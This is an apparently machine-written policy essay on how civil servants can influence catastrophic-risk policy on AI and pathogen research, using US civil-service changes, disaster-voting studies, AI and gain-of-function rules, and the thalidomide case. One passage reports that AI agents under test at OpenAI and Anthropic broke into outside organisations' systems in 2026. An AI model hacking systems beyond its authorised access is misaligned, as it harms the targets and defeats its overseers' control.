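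The rule took effect in March 2026. The roughly 8,000 posts that Trump moved in June are only about 0.4 percent of the federal workforce, but the move triples the number of people the government can dismiss without giving a reason. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that the posts include regulation writers, lawyers who help set policy, policy advisers and senior staff of policy offices. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* found that some of the listed posts involve AI. The director who decides whether a draft rule on DNA screening goes any further may well have lost job protection, though the junior official drafting it has probably kept hers.

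People in these posts lose their appeal rights and cannot challenge their reclassification. They can still sue over discrimination or retaliation, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). But their own agencies now investigate claims of retaliation against whistleblowers, which the Office of Special Counsel used to do. An official in one of these posts who made a complaint like Bright's would have to take it to the department she was accusing. An opinion piece, National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), points out that the general counsel who judges such a complaint may owe his job to the president.

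Kupor says agencies will use no loyalty tests, whistleblowers remain protected and the schedule is not a tool for mass layoffs. A senior official told reporters in June that there were no plans to add more posts. WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026), an NPR report, says the administration has not ruled out adding more.

Opponents are challenging the schedule in two federal courts. In Maryland, unions and an environmental employees' group merged their lawsuits in March, as Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026) reported. They argue that the schedule violates federal statutes and the Constitution, and that the government decided on it arbitrarily. In Washington, a whistleblower organisation and an association of federal employees and retirees updated their case after the June order. They argue in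 Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) that the statutory exception the schedule relies on covers only political appointees. Neither court appears to have ruled on the schedule's legality.

A separate dispute concerns whether the president can dismiss officials on his constitutional authority alone. If his lawyers ultimately win, it will hardly matter which officials are on the list. Judge Furman ruled against such dismissals in October, but the full Federal Circuit, an appeals court, had agreed in June to hear another case on the question (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*).

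### Does weaker protection silence advice?

Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told NPR that officials are less likely to give the president bad news if they expect to be fired for it. He mentioned two recent cases. Trump's government fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after a preliminary report from the agency contradicted the president's claim that American air strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear enrichment sites. Trump also replaced the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a disappointing jobs report.

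Both were political appointees with no job protection, so the cases show what can happen to unprotected officials who deliver bad news. Both agencies had reported the bad news, so the cases do not show anyone keeping quiet. Their successors may act differently, and an outsider cannot easily detect a warning that somebody decided not to write.

In the lawsuit over the essay question about Trump's policies, a union member swore that she feared an honest answer would hurt her application, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*. But she was applying for a job, not advising a superior. About 94 percent of the more than 40,000 public comments on the proposed schedule opposed it, but many commenters had a strong interest in the outcome.

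In 2014 Japan gave its prime minister more power to appoint and dismiss senior officials. According to the Institute for Government, critics say the change gave officials a strong incentive to curry favour with political leaders and contributed to corruption scandals. In Germany, ministers can retire officials in the two most senior ranks without giving a reason, but the officials keep their full pension rights. This presumably makes honest disagreement less frightening, and a government that wanted both control and candour could copy the arrangement.

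Most of the research measures agency performance rather than how frankly officials speak. In *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008), the political scientist David Lewis found that the George W. Bush administration itself rated programmes run by career managers higher than those run by political appointees. Frank advice might be one reason, but career managers also tended to have more experience and stay longer.

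The new schedule may eventually provide better evidence. Researchers could compare offices whose directors lost protection in June with similar offices whose directors kept it, and see whether the first group now reports fewer unwelcome findings to superiors. They would need to account for existing differences between the groups, because the administration chose which posts would lose protection based on their influence over policy.

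## Which obstacles lie beyond any one official?

An official with a secure job can warn her minister frankly, but the minister may believe her and still do nothing. Elections, economic competition between countries and military rivalry all give governments reasons to put off acting on rare dangers, and no official can remove these pressures. They strongly influenced what happened to two American policies, one on advanced AI and one on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Yet some of what officials built under both policies remained after the presidents they served had left office.

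### How political pressure reaches an official's desk

An official who works on DNA screening rarely hears from voters. She feels electoral pressure when a special adviser asks what the minister can announce this spring, or when the Treasury asks for savings before the next election. If her work prevents an epidemic, that success is hard to announce or to count as savings.

An official usually encounters economic competition as a comment on a draft rule. The business ministry passes on a company's warning that customers will order their DNA abroad, and she can't easily disprove it because the company knows its customers better than she does. Government cost-benefit analysis may also work against her. Suppose, using invented figures, that a screening rule would prevent £500 million a year in expected harm worldwide, 3 percent of it in Britain, and would cost British companies £20 million in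 lost orders. British appraisals normally count only effects on people in Britain, so the benefit is £15 million and the rule fails. The rule would pass if many countries adopted it together, but that requires a negotiation between governments, which she cannot start alone.

Arguments about military rivalry tend to come from senior leaders, sometimes backed by secret evidence that an official isn't cleared to read. At a White House event on AI in September 2026, President Trump said there would be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. An official who proposes a six-month delay for testing has to answer that argument before anyone will discuss the tests.

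Rivalry can also help a cautious official if her proposal restricts the rival, as the 2022 chip export controls did. Another example is the pathogen policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July, which forbids federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". The policy also lets agencies request a 30-day review instead of the usual 90-day one when risky domestic research is critical to national security.

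### Do voters reward preparation?

The best-known evidence on elections comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They combined data on election results, federal spending and disaster damage in American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, removed changes that affected the whole country in a given year, and adjusted for the county's disaster damage and past votes.

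The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief in the three years before the election. In their model, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added

0.454 × ln(11 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.77

percentage points to the party's share of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes, had no detectable effect on votes.

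Yet preparedness seems to have been very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more of it, about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage over the next four-year election cycle, which is $7.37 for each dollar. They then added the savings in later cycles, reducing them by 17 percent for interest and 26 percent for wear over each four years:

7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15.

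A dollar spent on preparedness was worth about $15. This is an average, and additional projects may be worth less than the ones the government had already chosen. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told the researchers that they had felt this pressure. They said the agency had shifted from preparation towards relief partly because critics of its response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on its failure to help victims afterwards.

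The voting results are correlations and do not show what voters wanted. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not to relief that went to local governments for work such as clearing debris. They may simply have noticed the money they received.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69 percent wanted the government to prioritize disaster prevention over relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about Covid-19, gave similar results.

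The researchers also asked survey respondents about governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. Because people can be generous in surveys, the researchers also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all referendums put on the ballot this way, but 11 is a small sample.

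Both studies could be right. Survey respondents knew what the governor had done, but few real voters know whether anyone repaired the levee. Gilens and colleagues also cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If politicians neglect prevention because they misjudge voters, an official could correct the mistake by including polling in her advice. Voters' lack of attention would be harder to overcome, because she cannot campaign and reporters seldom cover a flood that did not happen. Neither study covered engineered viruses or AI, with which voters have much less experience.

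### From the 2023 AI order to the 2026 accord

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to make companies report on their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which probably no model had yet reached, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also gave federal agencies dozens of tasks with deadlines.

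Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump did so within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. Officials who worked on the order could not have prevented this with better drafting or access. But the repeal did not automatically undo the work agencies had finished. Three days later, Trump told officials to review that work and suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI.

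| What officials built | What happened to it | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on large training runs and safety tests | Ended | It depended on the order, and a permanent rule was unfinished |
| The AI Safety Institute | Survived under a new name | It had expert staff and work that suited a security agenda |
| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | Survived in new guidance from April 2025 | Agencies still needed someone to manage their use of AI |
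| Shared computing for academic researchers | Survived | It supported American research |
| A framework for screening synthetic DNA | Survived in part, with orders to replace it | Both parties feared biological weapons |

The reports were the part most directly concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, and the easiest to remove. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but did not finish it before the new president took office. A finished rule would have been harder to repeal because the department would normally have had to consult the public again, but a determined government could still have repealed it.

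The White House science office published the DNA framework in April 2024. It required researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 Trump gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the office missed the deadline. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes a federal standard, apparently the same one, that was due to change on October 13, 2026. Companies would then have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they did not resemble anything on a government list. Guidance on how to do this had not appeared by early October. A digest in Homeland Security News Wire also lists a report in the journal Science on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations. The idea of screening synthetic DNA had therefore outlasted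 the order that first made it part of federal AI policy.

Trump's approach to testing AI models was voluntary. His June 2026 order asked companies for early access to their models. On September 29, he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring worked. A committee of independent directors would receive the reports.

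The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. It creates no new system of regulation. Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord calls for independent auditors. Biden's order did not require them, but it made companies report their own test results to the government, whereas the accord's auditors report to the company's own board. An official who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a virus may therefore have to rely on a company choosing to tell her. IANS reports that, according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to put these steps into law. If Congress ever tries, officials will have several years of audits to learn from, provided the companies have carried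 them out and let officials see them.

### Twelve years of rules on pathogen research

In gain-of-function research, scientists change a pathogen to see what would make it more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread between mammals. In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked scientists already funded to pause voluntarily. That summer the government had admitted to a series of laboratory accidents. CDC staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency had sent out a sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

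Officials and scientific advisers spent more than two years deciding what should replace the pause. The White House science office published its guidance on January 9, 2017, eleven days before Obama left office. That December, Trump's health department turned the guidance into a review process, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, lifted the pause. The work continued despite the change of president, perhaps because few politicians were paying attention to it.

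Covid-19 ended that, as scientists, intelligence agencies and politicians argued over whether the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and gain-of-function research became a partisan subject. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter and broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before it was due to start, Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. NIH sent out its first instructions two days later, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

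The U.S. government's new policy on high-risk life sciences research bans federal funding for work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it resist vaccines. If an experiment only might produce one of these outcomes, a single independent body must review it first. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and those who answer falsely can lose federal funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

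Officials had written much of the new policy years earlier. The seven outcomes follow, almost word for word, a list in the government's 2012 policy on research that people could misuse. Universities must still have a review committee and a named contact, as a 2014 policy required, although the contact has a new title. The government needed to define what it was banning, and probably found it easiest to use a definition scientists already knew. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, praises the policy for combining several complicated policies into one, which was also an aim of the Biden policy it replaced.

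The new policy drops other parts of the earlier ones. It judges the risk of each experiment, where earlier policies relied heavily on lists of named pathogens. The 2017 guidance let officials fund even very dangerous work if they thought the benefits justified it. The new policy rules this out for research that meets the definition, mainly because the president and his appointees had already decided that such work should stop.

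Microbiologists think the ban goes too far. Their professional society, the ASM, warned that the ban's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer would rather the government invested in safer laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban's effect will depend on how reviewers interpret phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences", which leaves officials a good deal of discretion. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and the review system is running.

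The rules still don't stop a company from doing the same experiment with its own money. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that the policy itself says that only further legislation can ensure that all such research stops. Officials can draft that legislation, but they cannot make Congress pass it. The policy also doesn't ban funding for AI models that design pathogens, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy tells the White House science office to convene a group to monitor these models.

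### Does it take a disaster?

Several officials in Nathan and Hyams's study thought that governments change only after something terrible happens. The AI incidents of 2026 partly tested this idea. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Two months later, the companies signed an accord that included controls to stop models from hacking into unauthorised systems.

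The incidents probably helped to produce that promise, but they were not disasters in any ordinary sense, and nobody is known to have died. The government also didn't need them to start acting, since White House staff had drafted the June order before the break-ins because they were worried about what a new model could do. In Britain, Andy Burnham announced his Cabinet committee on AI after both a cyber-attack on a government department and a written warning from officials.

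Someone who believes that only disasters matter could answer that all this produced very little. The American measures were voluntary, and on the day of the accord Trump said that the country should not "stifle" AI. The incidents led the president and the executives to meet, but competition with China and between the companies seems to have limited what they would agree to. So far the incidents are consistent with the narrower claim that a binding federal law on AI requires a disaster, though nobody can say yet whether a disaster would be enough.

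Older cases count against even the narrower claim. In 1976 NIH issued safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and made them a condition of funding. It did so without an outbreak forcing it to, after scientists worried about the new technique had paused some experiments themselves and asked for rules. The 2014 funding pause followed accidents in which nobody fell ill.

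Disasters can also push governments toward unhelpful policies. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that suffered more damage received more relief but not significantly more money to prepare for the next disaster. After Covid-19, the United States concentrated on dangerous experiments, which would have been right if a laboratory had caused the pandemic but much less useful if the virus had come from an animal market. A disaster makes people want action, and those in office at the time have a large say in what the government does.

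### Ordinary delay and rules that last

Voters, companies and foreign rivals do not explain every failure in these two histories. Trump and the director of NIH both wanted a new pathogen policy, yet the government missed its own deadline by most of a year. DNA companies were about to face a new screening standard without the guidance they needed to apply it. These delays look more like the accidental neglect that Nathan and Hyams thought insiders could correct, though political disagreements or staff cuts may have contributed. CSER, the Cambridge research centre, lists similar weaknesses inside government, including slow responses to new issues, too little technical expertise and "failure of imagination". An official can do something about all of these weaknesses without changing how anyone votes.

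Rules and committees can also outlast the people who oppose or ignore them. The 1976 guidelines are still in force. In August 2026, NIH published a draft replacement, *Request for Comment* (2026), that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research. It would keep and strengthen the local biosafety committees that the guidelines set up.

Long-lived rules can also keep their original gaps. The guidelines have always depended mainly on federal funding, so they have never covered every private laboratory, and half a century later the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research has the same gap. Nor can an official who helps write a lasting rule control what later governments do with it. The people who wrote the list of seven outcomes in 2012 wanted closer review of such research, but fourteen years later another government used nearly the same words to stop funding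 it.

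## How much difference does it make who holds the post?

The list of dangerous experiments that American officials wrote in 2012 might have looked much the same if other people had held their jobs. Crediting an official with a result requires comparing it with what would have happened if someone else had held the post or nobody had acted. Economists have made this comparison for officials who buy supplies or process benefit claims, and have often found that replacing a weak official with a strong one changes results by a tenth or more. For officials who propose new policies, the only evidence is single cases and rough guesses, and most of the guesses don't consider what someone else in the job would have done.

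### Following officials from one office to another

Suppose a hospital pays very little for rubber gloves. Its buyer may be good at her job, or the hospital may pay its bills on time and so attract cheap suppliers whoever does the buying. A researcher who sees this buyer only at this hospital cannot tell which explanation is right. But if the buyer moves to a school and the school's prices fall, while the hospital's prices rise under her successor, she probably made the difference.

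With enough moves, economists can estimate a separate effect for each official and each organisation:

log of price = type of item + effect of official + effect of organisation + everything else.

This works only if nothing else that affects prices changes when an official moves. A new hospital director might hire a better buyer and also start paying suppliers on time, and the buyer's estimated effect would then include the effect of prompt payment. Researchers therefore check whether prices were already falling before the move. They also compare the gain from switching to a better buyer with the loss from switching to a worse one. If organisations were choosing buyers who suited them unusually well, the gains would be larger than the losses.

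*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) applied this method to 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. The study covered only standard goods and used the text of the contracts to compare prices for similar items. Organisations changed the official they bought through 65,000 times. When an organisation switched from an official in the worst quarter to one in the best, its prices fell by 18 percent on average. The fall was immediate, and prices rose by about as much when an organisation switched in the other direction.

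The good buyers filled in documents correctly and attracted more bidders. By contrast, when an orphanage in Saratov needed winter boots, the official disqualified a firm because its application did not give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids followed, and the price the orphanage paid was less than 10 percent below the maximum.

Best and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the variation in prices to officials and organisations, about half to each. In a 2018 version of the study the share was 60 percent, so the figure depends a good deal on the method. The 39 percent is also a comparison of standard deviations, which measure how widely prices spread. Using variance, the square of the standard deviation and the more usual measure, the share is about 15 percent, and officials alone account for about 4 percent. Still, Russia spends about $86 billion a year on these purchases. If the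 worst quarter of officials bought as well as someone at the 75th percentile, the government would save 4.6 percent, or roughly $4 billion.

The person who carries out a policy can also change its effect. During part of each year, Russia favoured bidders who offered Russian-made goods. Prices fell by 12 percent where the least effective quarter of officials applied this rule, but by only 0.7 percent where the most effective quarter did. The larger fall occurred because the rule drew in local firms that the least effective officials had been deterring.

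Managers can matter too. *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia 2022) followed 851 managers across 494 offices of the Italian agency that handles pensions and benefits, from 2011 to 2017. It measured productivity as the number of claims each office processed per worker, giving more weight to claims that should take longer. About a quarter of the managers worked in more than one office, partly because an anti-corruption law makes the heads of main offices move every five years. A manager one standard deviation better than average, which usually means better than about five in six managers, raised an office's productivity by 10 percent.

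These managers had little power to hire or fire anyone. According to Fenizia, when a better manager took over, productivity rose mainly because older workers retired and the office kept up its output without them. She found no loss of quality. Even so, differences between managers explained only 9 percent of the variation in productivity, about a third as much as lasting differences between offices. In a later paper, Fenizia found that managers' recorded characteristics explained only a limited part of the variation, so the agency might struggle to identify good managers from their CVs.

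Not every study finds an effect. In *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, Janke, Propper and Sadun found little evidence that top managers affected the performance of English public hospitals. They based this partly on following chief executives who moved from one hospital to another. The hospitals have about 4,500 employees on average, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU. Chief executives may be too removed from the work on the wards to change much in a few years, whereas Russian buyers fill in the tenders themselves.

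### Why new policies are harder to study

These economists measured the right thing, because they compared officials with other people who held the same job. But the method needs many similar tasks with countable results. Muñoz and Otero point out in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* that objective and verifiable measures of performance are rare in the public sector. An official working on agenda-setting may propose only one rule on DNA screening in ten years. If the rule passes, nobody can count the epidemics it prevented, and two ministers may disagree about whether it was a good rule.

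Differences between officials might be smaller in policy work than in purchasing, because lawyers, Treasury officials and ministers all check and change a proposal before it takes effect. Or they might be larger, because no form specifies which danger an official should raise and one decision can have effects for decades. Research on glove prices and pension claims cannot settle which is true, but it makes it less likely that officials are interchangeable, since they differ measurably even where rules prescribe nearly every step.

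### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell a sedative, thalidomide, in the United States under the name Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor, had been a medical reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration for a month. In a memoir quoted by the Washington public broadcaster WETA in *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she recalls that her supervisors gave her the file because they expected a sleeping pill to be an easy case.

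A 1938 law gave the agency 60 days to reject a new drug if it was not satisfied that the drug was safe, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling it. Kelsey had no data showing thalidomide was dangerous, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains, but Merrell had not given her convincing data that it was safe. Whenever she asked for more, the 60 days could start again. This happened several times, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

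Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* describes why she persisted. In December 1960 the British Medical Journal published reports of nerve damage in people who took thalidomide, which she found a strange side effect for a sleeping pill. During the war she had found that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine, a malaria drug, so she also wondered what thalidomide might do to a fetus. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following spring.

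Most policy officials need several people's approval to act, but Kelsey could block thalidomide by continuing to withhold hers, unless Merrell satisfied her or persuaded her superiors to overrule her. Her veto covered only sales, however. The law hardly regulated drug trials, and Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. The official count of affected American babies is 17, which may be too low. A group of American survivors and their families was still lobbying the government for support in September 2024, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*.

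Canada is the closest comparison because the same company applied there at about the same time. Merrell won Canadian approval on November 22, 1960, and began selling the drug on prescription in April 1961, according to a judgment of Canada's Federal Court of Appeal. Thalidomide.ca's *The Canadian Tragedy* says the Canadian authorities apparently did not question the company's evidence. The drug stayed on sale in Canada for about three months after Germany and Britain withdrew it, according to The Conversation's *We need answers to the thalidomide tragedy to ensure drug safety today*.

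Canada later compensated about 100 survivors. The United States had ten times as many people, so a similar approval might have left around 1,000 American survivors. WETA counts more than 2,500 affected babies in West Germany, which would scale to about 8,000 in the United States. That estimate is probably too high, because Germans had been taking the drug for four years and could at first buy it without a prescription.

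These figures are estimates of what the American refusal achieved. Kelsey's share of the credit depends on what another reviewer would have done. A chemist and a pharmacologist examined the application with her, and the pharmacological part had problems too. The historian Warsh (2018) notes that heroic accounts often leave out this team and the new professional standards it was applying. Kelsey called the refusal "a team effort". She also drew on the inside knowledge of Barbara Moulton, a former reviewer who had publicly criticised the agency.

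However, many of the agency's medical reviewers worked part-time, were poorly paid and sympathised with the drug industry. Kelsey recalled at least one drug that went on sale because nobody had acted by the sixtieth day. Even a careful reviewer who objected twice and then gave in early in 1961 would have let Merrell sell thalidomide for most of a year before anyone knew about the birth defects. If an average reviewer had an even chance of holding out, which is only a guess, Kelsey deserves about half the credit for preventing the harm that thalidomide would have caused.

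She is also famous because the drug turned out to be dangerous. A reviewer who resisted approving a useful medicine just as firmly would have harmed the patients who needed it, and few people would know her name.

Kelsey's success is good evidence about posts that carry a veto, such as those of officials who grant export licences or approve risky experiments. It is much weaker evidence about officials who draft options for a minister, because the minister can decide without them if they keep insisting on more evidence.

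### Dividing the budget by the number of officials

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, reviews the British civil service in *Policy-oriented government jobs* and discusses how much influence people who join can expect. The review opens with a story from 1997, when Tony Blair told Alan Milburn, a new health minister, that the government had no health policy and that he should get one. Milburn met Graham Winyard, the deputy chief medical officer, who says their meeting produced the idea for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. Milburn was looking for ideas, though, so he might have taken a similar one from somebody else.

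80,000 Hours estimates how much is at stake for each official by dividing the government's budget by the number of civil servants. A British civil servant once made a similar calculation, but first assumed that politics and other constraints lock in 99 percent of the £850 billion in spending, leaving £8.5 billion open to influence.

| Who shares the money | Calculation | Each person's share |
|---|---|---|
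| All civil servants | £802bn ÷ 419,400 | £1.9m |
| Senior civil servants | £802bn ÷ 5,100 | £157m |
| Policy staff, counting 1% of spending | £8.5bn ÷ 25,000 | £340,000 |
| Treasury spending officials, counting 1% of spending | £8.5bn ÷ 200 | £42.5m |

The civil servant's own figure for the Treasury officials was £34 million, which would be right for 250 people but not for 200. This mistake matters less than the assumption that 1 percent of spending is open to influence, which nobody has measured. Each policy official's share would fall to £34,000 if the proportion were 0.1 percent and rise to £1.7 million if it were 5 percent.

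These calculations also count the same money more than once. If 200 Treasury officials control the £8.5 billion between them, the other policy staff cannot control it too, and crediting all of it to either group leaves no share for ministers, special advisers or lobbyists. An official's influence over spending is also worth only the extra good it produces. An official who moves £1 million from a programme that does £1 million of good to one that does £1.2 million of good has added £200,000. The civil servant who made the calculation seems to have understood this, and guessed that only about 1 percent of policy officials do more good than someone who gives £30,000 a year to very effective charities.

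80,000 Hours suggests that a talented official could improve how well budgets are spent by 1 to 10 percent, but says that this is based on rough impressions. For a senior official with a nominal £157 million share of the £802 billion budget, that would be a gain of £1.6 million to £15.7 million a year. If all 5,100 senior officials made the larger gain, they would improve the value of the whole budget by a tenth, even without any contribution from more junior officials. Much of the budget goes on pensions, benefits and debt interest, which an official cannot easily redirect.

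A Treasury official told 80,000 Hours that she had determined how £250 million was spent in her policy area, because ministers were examining only larger sums. She did this by persuading senior civil servants, who could also claim some of the credit. If her choice did 5 percent more good than the one they would otherwise have made, the gain was worth £12.5 million. But her choice of career added nothing to that gain if someone else in her job would have recommended the same thing.

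80,000 Hours based the review on conversations with eight civil servants and a few other people with experience of government. Five of the eight were on a graduate scheme, so they had seen little of what senior officials can do. 80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills* divides $1.7 trillion of American federal spending in the same way, which gives about $700,000 for each federal employee and $425 million for each political appointee. 80,000 Hours thinks these figures are probably too high. Most of the American officials it spoke to could name a large good effect they had had, but it did not check their stories. It also reports that many civil servants do not feel they have much influence.

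Budgets are a particularly poor measure of an official's influence on catastrophic risk. A rule that makes companies screen DNA orders costs the government very little, so getting it adopted would hardly change these figures, even if the rule prevented an epidemic.

Another way to estimate the difference is to count decisions. One official with decades of experience in several British departments believes that civil servants make 90 percent of detailed decisions, and that ministers accept their recommendations at least 95 percent of the time. The official also thinks that 90 percent of civil servants' decisions keep things as they are. If these figures are right, civil servants would change something in only 9 percent of all detailed decisions, while ministers would make 10 percent themselves.

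Ministers' high rate of agreement is also weaker evidence of officials' influence than it looks. If an official drops four proposals that she expects the minister to refuse and submits a fifth, the minister may agree every time and still determine the policy.

### What would a replacement have done?

A better estimate would start with the events that have to happen before an official can make a difference. Suppose she wants a rule on screening DNA orders. Let *w* be the chance that she is in post when a policy window opens, *a* the chance that the rule then passes with her there, and *r* the chance that it passes with whoever would otherwise have had the job. She raises the chance that the rule passes by

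*w* × (*a* − *r*).

The following figures are invented, and only show how the calculation works. Let *w* be 30 percent, *a* 50 percent and *r* 40 percent, and suppose the rule would have a 20 percent chance if the post were empty. Compared with an empty post, the official adds

0.30 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.09,

or 9 percentage points. But a replacement would have added 0.30 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 6 points. Taking the job therefore raises the chance that the rule passes by only 3 points, a third of what it would seem to be if she forgot about the replacement.

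Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Input | Range | Difference she makes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is in post when the window opens | 17% to 37% | 1.7 to 3.7 |
| Chance that the rule passes with her | 45% to 60% | 1.5 to 6 |
| Chance that the rule passes with a replacement | 20% to 55% | 9 to −1.5 |

Most of the uncertainty about how much difference the official makes comes from not knowing who would otherwise hold the post. A one-point change in *a*, the percentage chance that the DNA screening rule passes if she has the job, affects the answer as much as a one-point change in *r*, the chance that it passes if someone else does. But she knows much less about the other candidates than about herself, so the range for *r* has to be wider. At the low end, nobody else would have worked on DNA screening. At the high end, another candidate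 would have done the job better, and the rule is less likely to pass because she applied.

She can narrow this range a little by finding out what previous holders of the post did and who usually applies for it. The official who made the 1 percent calculation thought that some junior civil servants are two to five times as effective as others, but that the gap is smaller in senior and powerful posts. If so, the runner-up for an important job is probably nearly as capable as the person who gets it. Any difference she makes is then more likely to come from knowing or caring about a danger that the runner-up would have ignored than from greater competence. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people to look for a clear "edge" over a typical civil servant. The minister still decides how much of her time should go to that danger.

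A replacement might also have achieved the same thing later. If the rule halves a 1 percent yearly chance of an epidemic, as in the earlier example, and would have passed four years later without her, she has lowered the chance by about 2 percentage points in total, however long the rule lasts. But a few years can matter a great deal. Kelsey held up thalidomide's approval for only about a year before doctors discovered that the drug caused birth defects.

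### Inside or outside government?

Someone who cares about catastrophic risk could also work for a think tank, a university, a campaign group or a company. People who favour government jobs point out that an official still has to put an outsider's idea in front of the minister. A British civil servant who worked on AI policy noticed that the academics who gave advice often had more than 20 years of experience in their field, while the officials who decided what to do with the advice had one or two. A newcomer might therefore influence policy much sooner as an official than as an expert.

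The official who thinks civil servants make 90 percent of detailed decisions also believes that campaigners overrate their influence, because what ministers hear at a roundtable rarely sways them. This may be truer in London than in Washington, where members of Congress often add provisions to bills and an outsider needs to persuade only one office. 80,000 Hours notes that companies spend around $4 billion a year lobbying the federal government, and probably wouldn't if it had no effect. Outsiders who want stricter AI rules have to compete with some of that lobbying.

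The strongest argument for working outside government is that a department will fill a vacancy whether or not a particular person applies, while a new research project or campaign may not happen without the person who starts it. Outsiders can also stay with one subject, criticise a minister in public and try to change what voters want. Officials can do little of this, so outsiders have an advantage when the obstacle is political opposition rather than neglect.

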